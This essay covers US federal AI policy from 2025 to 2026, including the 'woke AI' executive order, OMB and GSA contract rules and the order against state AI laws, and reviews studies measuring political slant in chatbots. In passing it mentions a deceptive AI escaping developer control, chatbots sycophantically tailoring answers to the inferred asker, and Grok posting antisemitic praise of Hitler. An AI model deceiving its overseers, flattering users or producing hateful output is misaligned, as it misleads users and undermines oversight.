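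CAISI continued testing for weapons and hacking risks, but the future of research on loss of control was less certain. Lutnick had asked for a focus on "demonstrable" risks, and the danger from a deceptive system like the one Bowman described is hard to demonstrate in advance. Lutnick might have wanted to exclude speculative fears in general, or he might just have meant that CAISI should measure risks rather than argue about them. AISI's scientists had mostly been measuring them already.

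In September 2025, CAISI also published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It measured the models' abilities, how easily attackers could hijack them, and how often they repeated misleading Chinese government narratives. There are good security reasons to check a rival power's chatbot for propaganda, but a federal agency grading the accuracy of chatbots' political answers is closer to what Cruz had feared than one testing their hacking skills.

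The consortium of outside researchers, which started in 2024 with about 200 partners, kept "safety" in its name for another year, until NIST dropped the word in May 2026. The National (2026) reported NIST's explanation that the new name reflected "newly expanded goals", including AI innovation and adoption, and that the change would help carry out Trump's action plan. Six task groups would work on ways to measure and evaluate AI.

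## The July 2025 order on "woke AI"

Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", at an AI summit in Washington on July 23, 2025. He told the audience that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The same day, the White House published the AI Action Plan that his January order had called for. The Star's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025), an Associated Press story, described the order as the US government's first explicit attempt to shape the ideological behaviour of AI.

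The order is narrower than Trump's speech. It applies only to federal agencies' purchases of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and doesn't restrict what companies may offer the public.

### Three examples and two principles

The order, published as the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, opens with three examples of the problem:

1. A model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the founding fathers in pictures.
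2. A model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people, but made them for people of other races.
3. A model said that a user should not misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

The order names no company, but the first and third examples are Gemini's from February 2024, and the second seems to be Gemini's too. If so, all the order's examples come from one product's failures seventeen months earlier. Two of them involve pictures, although the order applies only to models that produce language. This is partly explained by the fact that a language model had been rewriting Gemini's picture requests.

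The order calls DEI one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies in AI and gives it a four-part definition. Hardly anyone defends two of the parts, which are distorting facts about race or sex and discriminating by race or sex. Another is manipulating how often people of each race or sex appear in a model's output, which describes Gemini well. The last is the "incorporation" of concepts such as critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. What this forbids is unclear, because a chatbot that accurately explains what sociologists mean by systemic racism could be seen as incorporating the concept or as just answering a question.

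The order also says that DEI "poses an existential threat to reliable AI". Here "existential" describes a threat to the quality of a product, whereas Harris had used the word in 2023 for harms that ruin one person's life. The order doesn't mention catastrophic risk, and its only reference to mass death is the hypothetical nuclear war in the third example.

Agencies may buy only models developed under two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, to put accuracy and objectivity first, and to admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan and not to slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI". It also forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers, unless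 the user asks for those judgments or can easily find out about them.

That last sentence contains two large exceptions. The first is for bias that nobody intentionally encoded, which would cover ChatGPT's reluctance to praise Trump if the model picked it up from its raters by accident. The second is for disclosure, and the order tells the budget office to let vendors comply by publishing a model's system prompt, specifications or test results. A company could apparently give its model a political outlook, say so, and still sell it to the government, though the order's preceding sentence, which requires neutrality, has no exception for disclosure.

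Trump left the details to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office. The process had four steps:

1. OMB had 120 days to issue guidance, which had to allow for technical limits and make appropriate exceptions for national security systems.
2. Agencies then had to put the two principles into every new contract for a language model, and into existing contracts where practicable.
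3. They had 90 days from the guidance to adopt procedures for checking that models complied.
4. If a vendor broke the terms and did not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency could end the contract and charge the vendor for decommissioning the model.

The fourth step could be expensive. An agency that has built a chatbot into its benefits processing might spend more to remove the chatbot than it paid for it.

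### Sacks, Krishnan and Rufo

Axios reported that two White House officials designed the order: David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's chief adviser on AI, and Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser. Sacks told reporters that of the ideologies the order targeted, "really DEI is the main one".

Sacks gave some of the credit to Christopher Rufo, the activist who in 2023 had called Biden's equity order "a special mandate for woke AI". Sacks wrote on X that when colleagues asked him how to define "woke", he told them "there's only one person to call". Rufo wrote in City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, that Sacks had asked him several weeks before the signing how to define "woke AI" and what principles would keep the government from buying it. Both men had reasons to play up Rufo's part, but the order's definition of DEI resembles the language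 of his earlier campaigns.

Rufo argued that AI companies have to choose values for their models, so the debate should be about which ones. Hochman had made much the same point in 2023, and it is a good one. Rufo's example was Anthropic, which had published a "constitution", a list of principles it uses in training. The list draws on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and, in Rufo's view, on critical race theory. He concluded that Anthropic had "what many consider the most left-wing-biased AI". The constitution is weak evidence for that, because a list of principles doesn't show how a model answers questions. Researchers can measure a model's answers directly.

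Rufo then named other places where he said companies had "baked an ideological formula" into their products, among them "system cards", "alignment principles" and "trust and safety rubrics". Trust and safety rubrics are for content moderation. System cards are reports that companies publish with new models. For the most advanced models, they cover risks such as whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Rufo also predicted that the most contested fight in AI would be over "alignment", by which he meant whether developers align models with an ideology or with America's national interest. Yudkowsky had adopted that word to get away from disputes over "safety", and his worry doesn't depend on whose values developers choose, because a system that escaped their control wouldn't serve DEI or the national interest.

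The man who helped define "woke" for the White House treated the terms used in catastrophic-risk research as part of the same ideology. None of this appears in the order, which doesn't mention alignment or system cards.

At the summit, according to Brookings, Trump said Biden had established "toxic diversity, equity, and inclusion ideology" in AI, and that developers knew at once it was the end of their development. He blamed equity for holding the industry back, although the main duties that Biden's order placed on AI developers concerned dangerous capabilities.

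### The Action Plan published the same day

The AI Action Plan, available in AGORA's online archive of AI policies as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), has a section on free speech and American values. It told NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for organisations that build or use AI. It also recommended that agencies buy only from developers of advanced language models who keep their systems free from "top-down ideological bias".

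Other sections asked for a good deal of work on catastrophic risk:

- **Weapons and hacking.** CAISI would test the most advanced models for national security risks, together with their developers. The plan said such models might soon pose new risks in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.
- **Biosecurity.** Institutions with federal research funding would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. The government would enforce this rather than rely on voluntary statements. The idea is that a terrorist with an AI-designed virus would still have to get its genetic material from somewhere.
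- **Interpretability and control.** The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would lead a programme on understanding what happens inside AI systems, controlling them, and making them harder to trick. The plan conceded that the "inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood".

This is the best evidence that the administration could tell AI safety apart from "woke AI". Its officials deleted three topics from NIST's framework by name and gave CAISI more testing to do, only weeks after Lutnick had accused CAISI's predecessor of censorship. If they had thought that testing models for bioweapons risks was a cover for progressive politics, they probably would not have ordered more of it. Brundage's hopeful reading of Vance's Paris speech looks fairly accurate in hindsight.

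The separation had limits. The plan justifies interpretability research mainly by the needs of the military, which can't easily rely on unpredictable systems when lives are at stake. It doesn't discuss whether an AI might deceive its developers and escape their control, although the same research would help with that. CAISI's tests would also depend on companies' cooperation, whereas Biden's order had required companies to report their test results. And the plan gave CAISI the political job of evaluating Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", which led to the DeepSeek evaluation two months later.

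Journalists could also confuse AI safety with "woke AI". Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025), an NPR story, reported that the White House would revise "federal guidelines for AI safety" to remove DEI, climate change and misinformation. This was accurate in the broad sense of "safety". But the story didn't mention the sections on weapons or biosecurity, so a reader might have concluded that Trump was simply cutting AI safety.

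### Grok

Earlier that month, xAI's chatbot Grok had posted a stream of antisemitic comments on X and praised Adolf Hitler. xAI blamed outdated code, particularly some of Grok's standing instructions. These included the line "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and a direction to be "maximally based", slang for holding strong opinions even if they are troubling.

Neither instruction mentions Jews or Hitler. xAI wanted a chatbot less timid than its rivals, and presumably nobody there intended it to express Nazi views. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told NPR that such failures happen when a company controls its data poorly and disables safeguards. The episode resembles Gemini's in that both companies added instructions to correct a political fault they saw in other AI systems, and got results that were absurd in the opposite direction.

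Trump signed his order about two weeks after Grok's comments, but the order's three examples of ideological bias were all progressive. NPR noted that few right-wing commentators had responded to the comments. Days after them, xAI won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI received contracts of the same size, and the Pentagon had probably chosen all four companies before Grok's comments, so the contract was not obviously a favour to xAI.

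The government's later decisions are harder to excuse. In September 2025 xAI agreed to supply Grok to federal agencies for eighteen months at 42 cents per agency, according to Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*. Grok also became available on GenAI.mil, a Defense Department platform open to more than three million people. Hickok belongs to one of several advocacy groups that complained to OMB that buying Grok violated Trump's order. They cited Grok's claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and its apparent doubts about how many people died in the Holocaust. The order's truth-seeking principle should apply to a chatbot that repeats Holocaust deniers' arguments. xAI said it had fixed the instructions behind the July comments, but Hickok wrote that as of March 2026 the administration had taken no action and was still expanding Grok's use.

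Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, also accused Republicans of a double standard, but with weaker evidence. Markey (2025) quoted Grok as saying that "xAI tried to train me to appeal to the right", and asked people to imagine the outrage if ChatGPT had said the reverse. Chatbots often say false things about their own training, so Grok's statement doesn't show much about what xAI did.

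### Is it legal, and who decides what is true?

On the day Trump signed the order, Markey wrote to the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, calling it "patently unconstitutional" and urging the companies to fight it. He argued that the First Amendment forbids the government to use its contracts to push companies towards political viewpoints, even if their chatbots were biased. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, made the narrower point that the Supreme Court has barred the government from using its spending to control what contractors say outside the work it is paying for.

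Defenders can reply that the government is a customer, and that an agency that wants a chatbot to summarise reports may ask for one that leaves out political commentary. Neil Chilson, a Republican and former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, told the Associated Press that the order "doesn't even prohibit an ideological agenda". He said it only requires companies to disclose any such agenda they intentionally build in, and called that "pretty light touch".

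The order's effect on the public depends on how companies comply. A company could write a separate system prompt for federal users and leave its public chatbot unchanged. Neil Sahota, a technologist who advises the United Nations, suggested that companies might release "anti-woke" versions to win government business. But training a separate model is expensive, so a company that complied through training would probably change the model for everyone. Rufo hoped for this wider influence, writing that because Washington is such a large customer, its requirements would "profoundly influence the future of artificial intelligence". His statement helps the critics because it suggests that the order was meant to affect more than the government's own chatbots.

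Jim Secreto, a former Biden official at the Commerce Department, compared the order to China's methods. Chinese regulators approve models before release and require them to filter out subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. Secreto acknowledged that Trump's approach was softer, but thought companies would censor themselves to keep federal money. Other experts quoted in Route Fifty's *Trump’s order to remove ‘woke’ AI from government may have ‘downstream impacts,’* (2025) also feared a chilling effect on speech. Chilson replied that the order doesn't require or forbid any particular model output. He is right that it contains no list of banned subjects. But Secreto's point was about incentives, and Republicans in Congress had made a similar one when they investigated whether the Biden administration pressured AI companies to suppress speech. Trump's pressure was at least public, so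 companies and courts could see the terms.

The charge of viewpoint discrimination is strongest against the words "such as DEI". A rule against slanting answers towards any ideology treats everyone alike, but once a president names one ideology as the example, vendors know which mistakes he cares about. Conservatives who see no problem with this might imagine a Democratic president banning models that favoured "ideological dogmas such as Christian nationalism".

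Some critics overstated their case. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, said there is "no such thing as woke AI", only AI that discriminates and AI that works for everyone. Gemini didn't clearly fit either description when it drew Black Nazis. Ringer said most of the "woke" examples she had seen were models refusing to confirm conspiracy theories or racist claims. That may be true of complaints on social media, but it doesn't describe any of the order's examples.

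The order's vagueness is a more serious problem. The Center for Democracy and Technology called neutrality an "impossible, vague standard" that the administration could use for its own ends. Sahota asked whether a statement about the importance of measles vaccination now counted as political. The order doesn't specify whether its truth-seeking principle or its neutrality principle takes precedence. A chatbot that described the evidence on vaccination accurately would satisfy the first, but an official who thought the subject was ideological might still object under the second.

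The order also doesn't specify who decides what is true. Hickok argues that language models cannot determine what is true because they only reflect patterns in their training data. This goes too far, since testers can measure how often a model gets facts right, and some models do much better than others. But this works only where people agree on the facts. On contested questions, either the vendor grades its own model, which Hickok considers a conflict of interest, or federal officials grade it, which worries people who fear censorship. An independent tester would help, but someone would still have to choose the tester and the questions.

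### From principles to paperwork

OMB issued its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), on December 11, 2025, three weeks late. In it, the budget director, Russell Vought, restated both principles but left out "such as DEI", the wording most open to a charge of viewpoint discrimination. The order itself still contained that phrase.

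Vought told agencies to ask every vendor of a language model for at least four things: its acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guides for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Agencies could also ask for the system prompt, the kinds of output that content filters block, or the results of bias tests, such as tests that ask a model matching questions about opposite political sides. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their procedures, and the guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

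Vought allowed for common sense in places, noting for instance that neutrality matters less than truthfulness for a tool that summarises cyberattacks. National security systems were exempt, though he encouraged agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. He also said the guidance doesn't govern agencies' work on general methods for testing AI, so CAISI could keep developing tests for dangerous capabilities.

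AI companies already published most of the required documents, and the people who had wanted them most were AI safety researchers and transparency advocates. Rufo had listed system cards among the places where companies hide an ideology, but under the guidance, companies could use them to show that a model was unbiased. Hickok thought the requirement was too weak, because Vought didn't say how detailed a card had to be. She pointed out that xAI released Grok 4 without one, later published a card in which it admitted political bias but said little about fixing it, and then left the word "bias" out of the card for Grok 4.1.

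The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, then spent most of 2026 turning the principles into a standard clause. Its draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was stricter than Trump's order in several ways. It covered AI systems in general, not just language models. It named DEI again, and it banned intentional ideological judgments without the order's exception for ones that users ask for or can see. It also gave vendors no set period to fix a problem before they became liable for decommissioning costs. After companies objected, GSA backed down in stages:

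| | March 2026 draft | June 2026 draft | October 2026 clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | No slant towards "ideological dogmas", with DEI as the example | No slant towards "ideological dogmas", with no example | "Reasonable efforts" to answer factual questions accurately and objectively |
| Decommissioning costs | Vendor pays if it loses the contract for breaking the principles | Vendor pays, up to a cap, only if it fails to fix the problem after written notice | No more than 25% of the affected order |
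| Suspending the model | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |

*GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (Crowell & Moring, 2026), a law firm's summary, describes the June changes, and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) gives the final terms. Between the June changes and the final terms, GSA received more than 75 comments. A contractors' coalition wrote that its members "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality", since many of them resell models that other companies built (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir, a major defence and software contractor, asked GSA to withdraw the rule and argued that it went against the Trump administration's own priorities. Companies didn't want to be liable for something they couldn't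 control. Their objections had little to do with free speech, and they seem to have influenced GSA more than the constitutional critics did.

The March draft prohibited AI systems from refusing government requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". This matters more for catastrophic risk than the draft's wording on DEI, because discretionary policies include not only a company's rule against writing partisan poems but also any rule about weapons or surveillance that goes further than the law requires. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* points out that GSA released the draft soon after the government's break with Anthropic. That dispute was about limits on military use. But the draft also required vendors to tell the government within seven days of any change that weakened a model's "safety guardrails", so GSA evidently wanted to keep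 some of them. The June version limited the government to the purposes of each contract and to features that the vendor sold commercially.

The final clause took effect on October 19, 2026, and GSA planned to add it to its main government-wide contracts in November, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The clause dropped most of the language about "unbiased AI principles" but kept the government's right to run its own tests of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026) reported that some of the earlier commenters were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

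Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government a model that wasn't truth-seeking were "pretty harsh". By December 2026, no agency had publicly cancelled a contract because a model broke the order's two principles. The order may still have influenced companies that wanted to avoid trouble, but this is hard to detect from outside. The day after the signing, OpenAI said its work on objectivity already made ChatGPT consistent with the order.

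### The order against state AI laws

On the day Vought issued his guidance, Trump signed another order, aimed at state AI laws. Congress had just declined to put a ban on such laws into the annual defence bill, according to Institute for Family Studies' *The far right is mobilizing against Trump AI czar David Sacks* (2025), a repost of a Verge article. The Action Plan had already suggested steering federal money away from states with burdensome AI rules, while promising not to interfere with "prudent laws". The December order went further by telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, telling the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous, and threatening some states' broadband funding.

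The order criticised only one state law by name, Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which covers decisions such as hiring and lending. It warned that the law might force AI models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on different groups. This extended the argument about woke chatbots to software that decides who gets a loan. The warning has some merit, because the most accurate available prediction of who will repay may produce different approval rates for different groups, and a lender that has to equalise those rates may lose some accuracy. But past data can also make a prediction unfair, and nobody can check whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

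The argument about false results doesn't apply to laws on catastrophic risk. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious incidents. It doesn't dictate what a model says. Yet Trump's order exposed SB 53 to the same lawsuits and funding threats as Colorado's law. A draft leaked in November had attacked SB 53 directly and dismissed the danger it addressed as speculative. The Institute for Family Studies' *David Sacks tried to kill state AI laws* (2025) describes how the draft alarmed many people in Washington for a different reason, which was how much power it would have given Sacks. The final order asked for a federal law that would override state laws but spare those on child safety. It made no such exception for laws on catastrophic risk.

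This order linked the two kinds of law as forms of state regulation. Trump's main complaint was that companies would have to follow as many as fifty different sets of rules, which applies equally to a law about loans and a law about pandemics. Sacks and his colleagues could have opposed both without confusing them. GovWin's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation*, a briefing for government contractors, predicted that states would challenge the order in court. Some states kept regulating. In November 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, her state's law on the most advanced models, along with what Crowell & Moring called "other AI safety laws".

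## How political slant in chatbots is measured

When Trump's July 2025 order demanded neutral models, most of the evidence for "woke AI" was screenshots, which can't show how often a chatbot gives slanted answers. Researchers have since tested chatbots on thousands of political questions. The results largely support the conservative claim that popular chatbots lean left on American politics. How far they lean depends heavily on the test, and it is much less clear that safety work is the reason.

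### Political questionnaires

The first researchers gave chatbots the quizzes that people take to find out their own politics. In January 2023, a German team concluded that ChatGPT had a "pro-environmental, left-libertarian orientation", as Brookings' *The politics of AI* reports. Many later studies used the Political Compass Test, 62 statements to agree or disagree with, and most also placed chatbots on the left.

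*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) showed that chatbots' scores on the Political Compass Test depend on how the test is given. Most earlier researchers had forced models to pick one of the test's multiple-choice answers. Models gave substantively different answers when they were free not to choose. Their answers also changed with the method used to force a choice, when the same statement was paraphrased, and when they could answer at length.

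Measured slant also changes with who is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave three questionnaires to six models. On 500 survey questions that sharply divide Americans, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 70–77% of the time. Adding a sentence in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican lowered the range to 14–43%, while claiming to be a progressive Democrat raised it only to 85–93%.

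Törnberg and Schimmel think the models partly fitted their answers to whoever seemed to be asking, and treated a questionnaire with no other context as coming from an academic who wanted liberal answers. When the researchers asked what the unidentified asker wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic-leaning option 75% of the time. Models' reports about their own behaviour are weak evidence, but the shift in their answers is hard to explain by a fixed ideology. This should give conservatives little reassurance, because a chatbot that tells users what they seem to want to hear isn't balanced, and users who haven't mentioned their politics still get left-leaning answers.

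### Asking Americans to judge the answers

In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models and had 10,007 Americans compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that Democrats and Republicans both saw nearly all the models as biased towards Democratic views. On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly every model's answer as left-leaning, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business.

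The most persuasive finding is that raters from both parties perceived a slant. If only Republicans had, they might have been expressing distrust of technology companies. The raters judged OpenAI's models the most slanted and Google's Gemini models the most neutral, fifteen months after the scandal over images generated by Gemini. A short instruction to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, especially among Republicans.

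Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked people whether they approved of an answer rather than which party it favoured. They recruited 7,434 Americans online, recorded their positions on issues such as abortion and gun control, and showed them answers to questions adapted from real Reddit posts. Here are the average approval scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, from people on each side of an issue:

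| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT 5.4, told to give each side a paragraph | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Four of the five models gave answers that pleased liberals more than conservatives. Grok's average looks neutral, but its answers leaned liberal on some issues, including abortion, and conservative on others, including deportation. Its answers also weren't especially popular with either side. On 19 of the 20 issues, another answer in the study was more popular than Grok's with one side and at least as popular with the other.

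The last row shows that the GPT model with the largest gap by default had almost no gap when told to present both sides. Conservatives approved of those answers more than they did of any model's default answers.

### Paired prompts

Conservatives who asked ChatGPT for poems about Trump and Biden in 2023 were using a rough version of the paired-prompt method. In the full method, a tester makes the same request from each political side many times and compares the answers for quality, hedging and refusal.

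Suppose a tester asks a model for 100 essays in favour of stricter gun laws and 100 against them. **These numbers are invented:**

| | For stricter gun laws | Against stricter gun laws |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 4 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
| Average quality of the essays written, out of 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Essays that argue against themselves | 24 of 96 (25%) | 72 of 96 (75%) |

The model gives opponents of stricter gun laws weaker essays than it gives supporters, and three-quarters of the opponents' essays include arguments for the other side. A tester who counted only refusals would miss this and report that the model was perfectly balanced. Individual users would miss it too, because each sees only the essay they asked for.

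A test that measures only essay quality can also miss slant. It would find none if the model refused 40 of the requests against gun laws but wrote equally good essays for all the other requests. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) report in *Refusal Is Not Scored* that bias tests often discard refusals before scoring. They put the refusals back and ran seven such tests on them, and none identified the difference in how often models refused. Their data concerned nationality rather than party, but a political test that discards refusals would miss the same kind of difference.

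Paired prompts can also expose bias in a model that takes no explicit position. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit best known for its work on catastrophic risk, have built one of the more demanding tests for left-wing bias. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 to attack Christianity and then Islam. The model criticised Christianity under ten headings, including colonialism and sexual shame. It declined to write a "blanket attack" on Islam and instead offered a shorter critique that mostly blamed particular laws, governments and movements.

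Phan and colleagues gave each model two scores, one for how similarly it framed matching topics and one for how helpful its answers were. They call the second score "Helpfulness Consistency", but it is an average over all the answers and doesn't compare the two sides. A model could do well on framing by hedging everything, or on helpfulness by arguing whatever it was told to. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% for framing and 76.3% for helpfulness. Grok 4.1 Fast led the well-known models with 47.4% and 87.6%, but the later Grok 4.3 scored only 25.2% for framing, the lowest in that group.

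### What the companies measured

OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of their own within five weeks of each other in late 2025, a few months after Trump's order. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, each topic in five versions from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
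- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than another
- refusing without a valid reason

On a scale from 0 (unbiased) to 1 (very biased), the older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Angry liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than angry conservative ones did.

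OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. The rate among political responses would be higher, because most people ask ChatGPT about something other than politics. If one response in a hundred were political, as a hypothetical figure, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. The test left out answers that use web search, and an OpenAI model graded the responses.

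Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The main score, even-handedness, is the share of pairs in which both sides got similarly deep, engaged and well-supported answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Counting refusals would have shown little of the difference between models, since even Llama 4 refused only 9% of requests. Anthropic also measured how often answers acknowledged opposing views. Opus 4.1 did so most often, in 46% of answers.

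Anthropic's own Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. The Claude models also ran with a system prompt that told them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. This may have raised Claude's scores relative to GPT-5's, although Gemini still came first. When GPT-5 graded the answers with the same instructions, it agreed with Sonnet about 92% of the time. They disagreed most over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Sonnet failed, in which one answer merely observed that the issue was complex.

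Stray and colleagues criticize company tests as proprietary and opaque, which is a little unfair to Anthropic, since it released its prompts and grading instructions. Their stronger objection is that the companies relied on models rather than the public to decide what was balanced. The methods also measure different things. A model could score well on Anthropic's test by writing equally good essays for both parties and still give a liberal answer to someone who just asks what the country should do about health care.

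### The Washington Post's test

The best-known test of 2026 used that last kind of question. In June the Washington Post put the questions from Westwood's study to six models, and a reporter sorted the answers by whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones, or both. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time. Its answers supported single-payer health care and abolishing the Electoral College. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* puts the share at 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing site Gab says it built on "conservative principles", gave only left-leaning arguments half the time.

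But the Post had limited every answer to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second side. A critic on the forum LessWrong repeated the test in *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* and removed the restrictions one after another:

| Share of answers with only left-leaning arguments | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
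| None of the Post's instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without "fringe" questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The critic counted a question as fringe if few Democrats took the supposedly left-wing position or few Republicans took the right-wing one. One such question was whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. Most Republicans would say no, so a chatbot that says no isn't showing a left-wing bias.

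The critic then looked at which side each answer favoured, and some of the slant reappeared. On the remaining questions, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left, compared with 29.5% of Claude's. GPT-5.5 usually described both sides and then leaned towards one. This result deserves extra weight because the critic had set out to rebut the Post.

OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the Post's findings, and Anthropic said the test didn't reflect how most people use Claude. The word limit makes the 80% figure a poor guide to ordinary conversations. The ranking of the two models is more reliable, because Claude leaned less to the left than GPT in the Post's test, the critic's and Stray's. At least for the 2026 models, these results don't support Rufo's description of Anthropic's AI as the one many people consider the most left-wing.

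### Training text, raters, rules and facts

Roose reports in *The Chatbot Culture Wars Are Here* that Musk, who has spent years trying to make Grok less progressive, has complained that the bias is hard to remove because the internet contains so much "woke content". There is decent evidence for this. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the text behind three openly documented models and used other language models to classify its politics. In the text for the first stage of training, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.66 and 2.55 to one.

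Ceron and colleagues also compared the text with the models' own positions in eight policy areas, such as migration and welfare. The two were strongly correlated (r = 0.88 on average), and most of the models already leaned the same way before any later training. The researchers didn't change the text and retrain the models, so they can't be sure that the text caused the lean. If it did, that would help explain why companies with very different politics, including xAI and Gab, ended up with chatbots that lean left. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from five countries and judged 14.5% of paired answers to be lopsided. The lopsided answers mostly concerned gender, immigration and climate change, and tilted the same way in every model.

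Raters may add to the slant. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) suggests that they might follow the norms of their own culture, or choose what they think their employers want. Companies often use raters' judgements to train a reward model, a program that scores a chatbot's answers during preference training. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, gave three publicly available reward models 13,855 pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements on the same topics, and all three scored the left-wing statements higher on average.

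Written policy can move a model toward neutrality or away from it. Instructing models to be neutral helped in Westwood's study. In the Post's test, Grok took a purely right-wing position on transgender rights, which The Decoder suspects was the result of deliberate intervention. That position matched Musk's public views, while Grok's answers on many other subjects still leaned left.

Accurate answers may sometimes favour the left. Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models solely to score true statements above false ones, after removing the few political examples they could find. In 11 of 12 cases, the models still scored left-wing statements higher. They leaned left on labour unions and renewable energy but right on taxes and the death penalty, and the researchers couldn't identify the cause. A chatbot that reports the scientific consensus on climate change will annoy some conservatives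 without being biased. But facts alone can't settle whether to abolish the Electoral College, so accuracy can't fully explain the slant.

### Does safety training cause the slant?

The case against "woke" safety work depends on whether teaching a model to avoid harm also teaches it progressive politics. If it does, conservatives have a reason to distrust safety training even when it has no political purpose.

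*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that training chatbots to be helpful, honest and harmless, as developers commonly do, inevitably gives them a left-leaning bias because these aims correlate strongly with left-leaning principles. The essay is an argument about values, not an experiment, and many conservatives would object to the idea that honesty is a left-leaning principle.

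*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* reports that chatbots often score further left than the same models did before their later training, but warns that models without this later training answer so incoherently that the comparison may be unreliable. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) concludes that bias about countries and geopolitics enters during later training, not from the original text. Ceron and colleagues examined the later training data for one model and found it more lopsided than the original text, with up to 6.28 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one.

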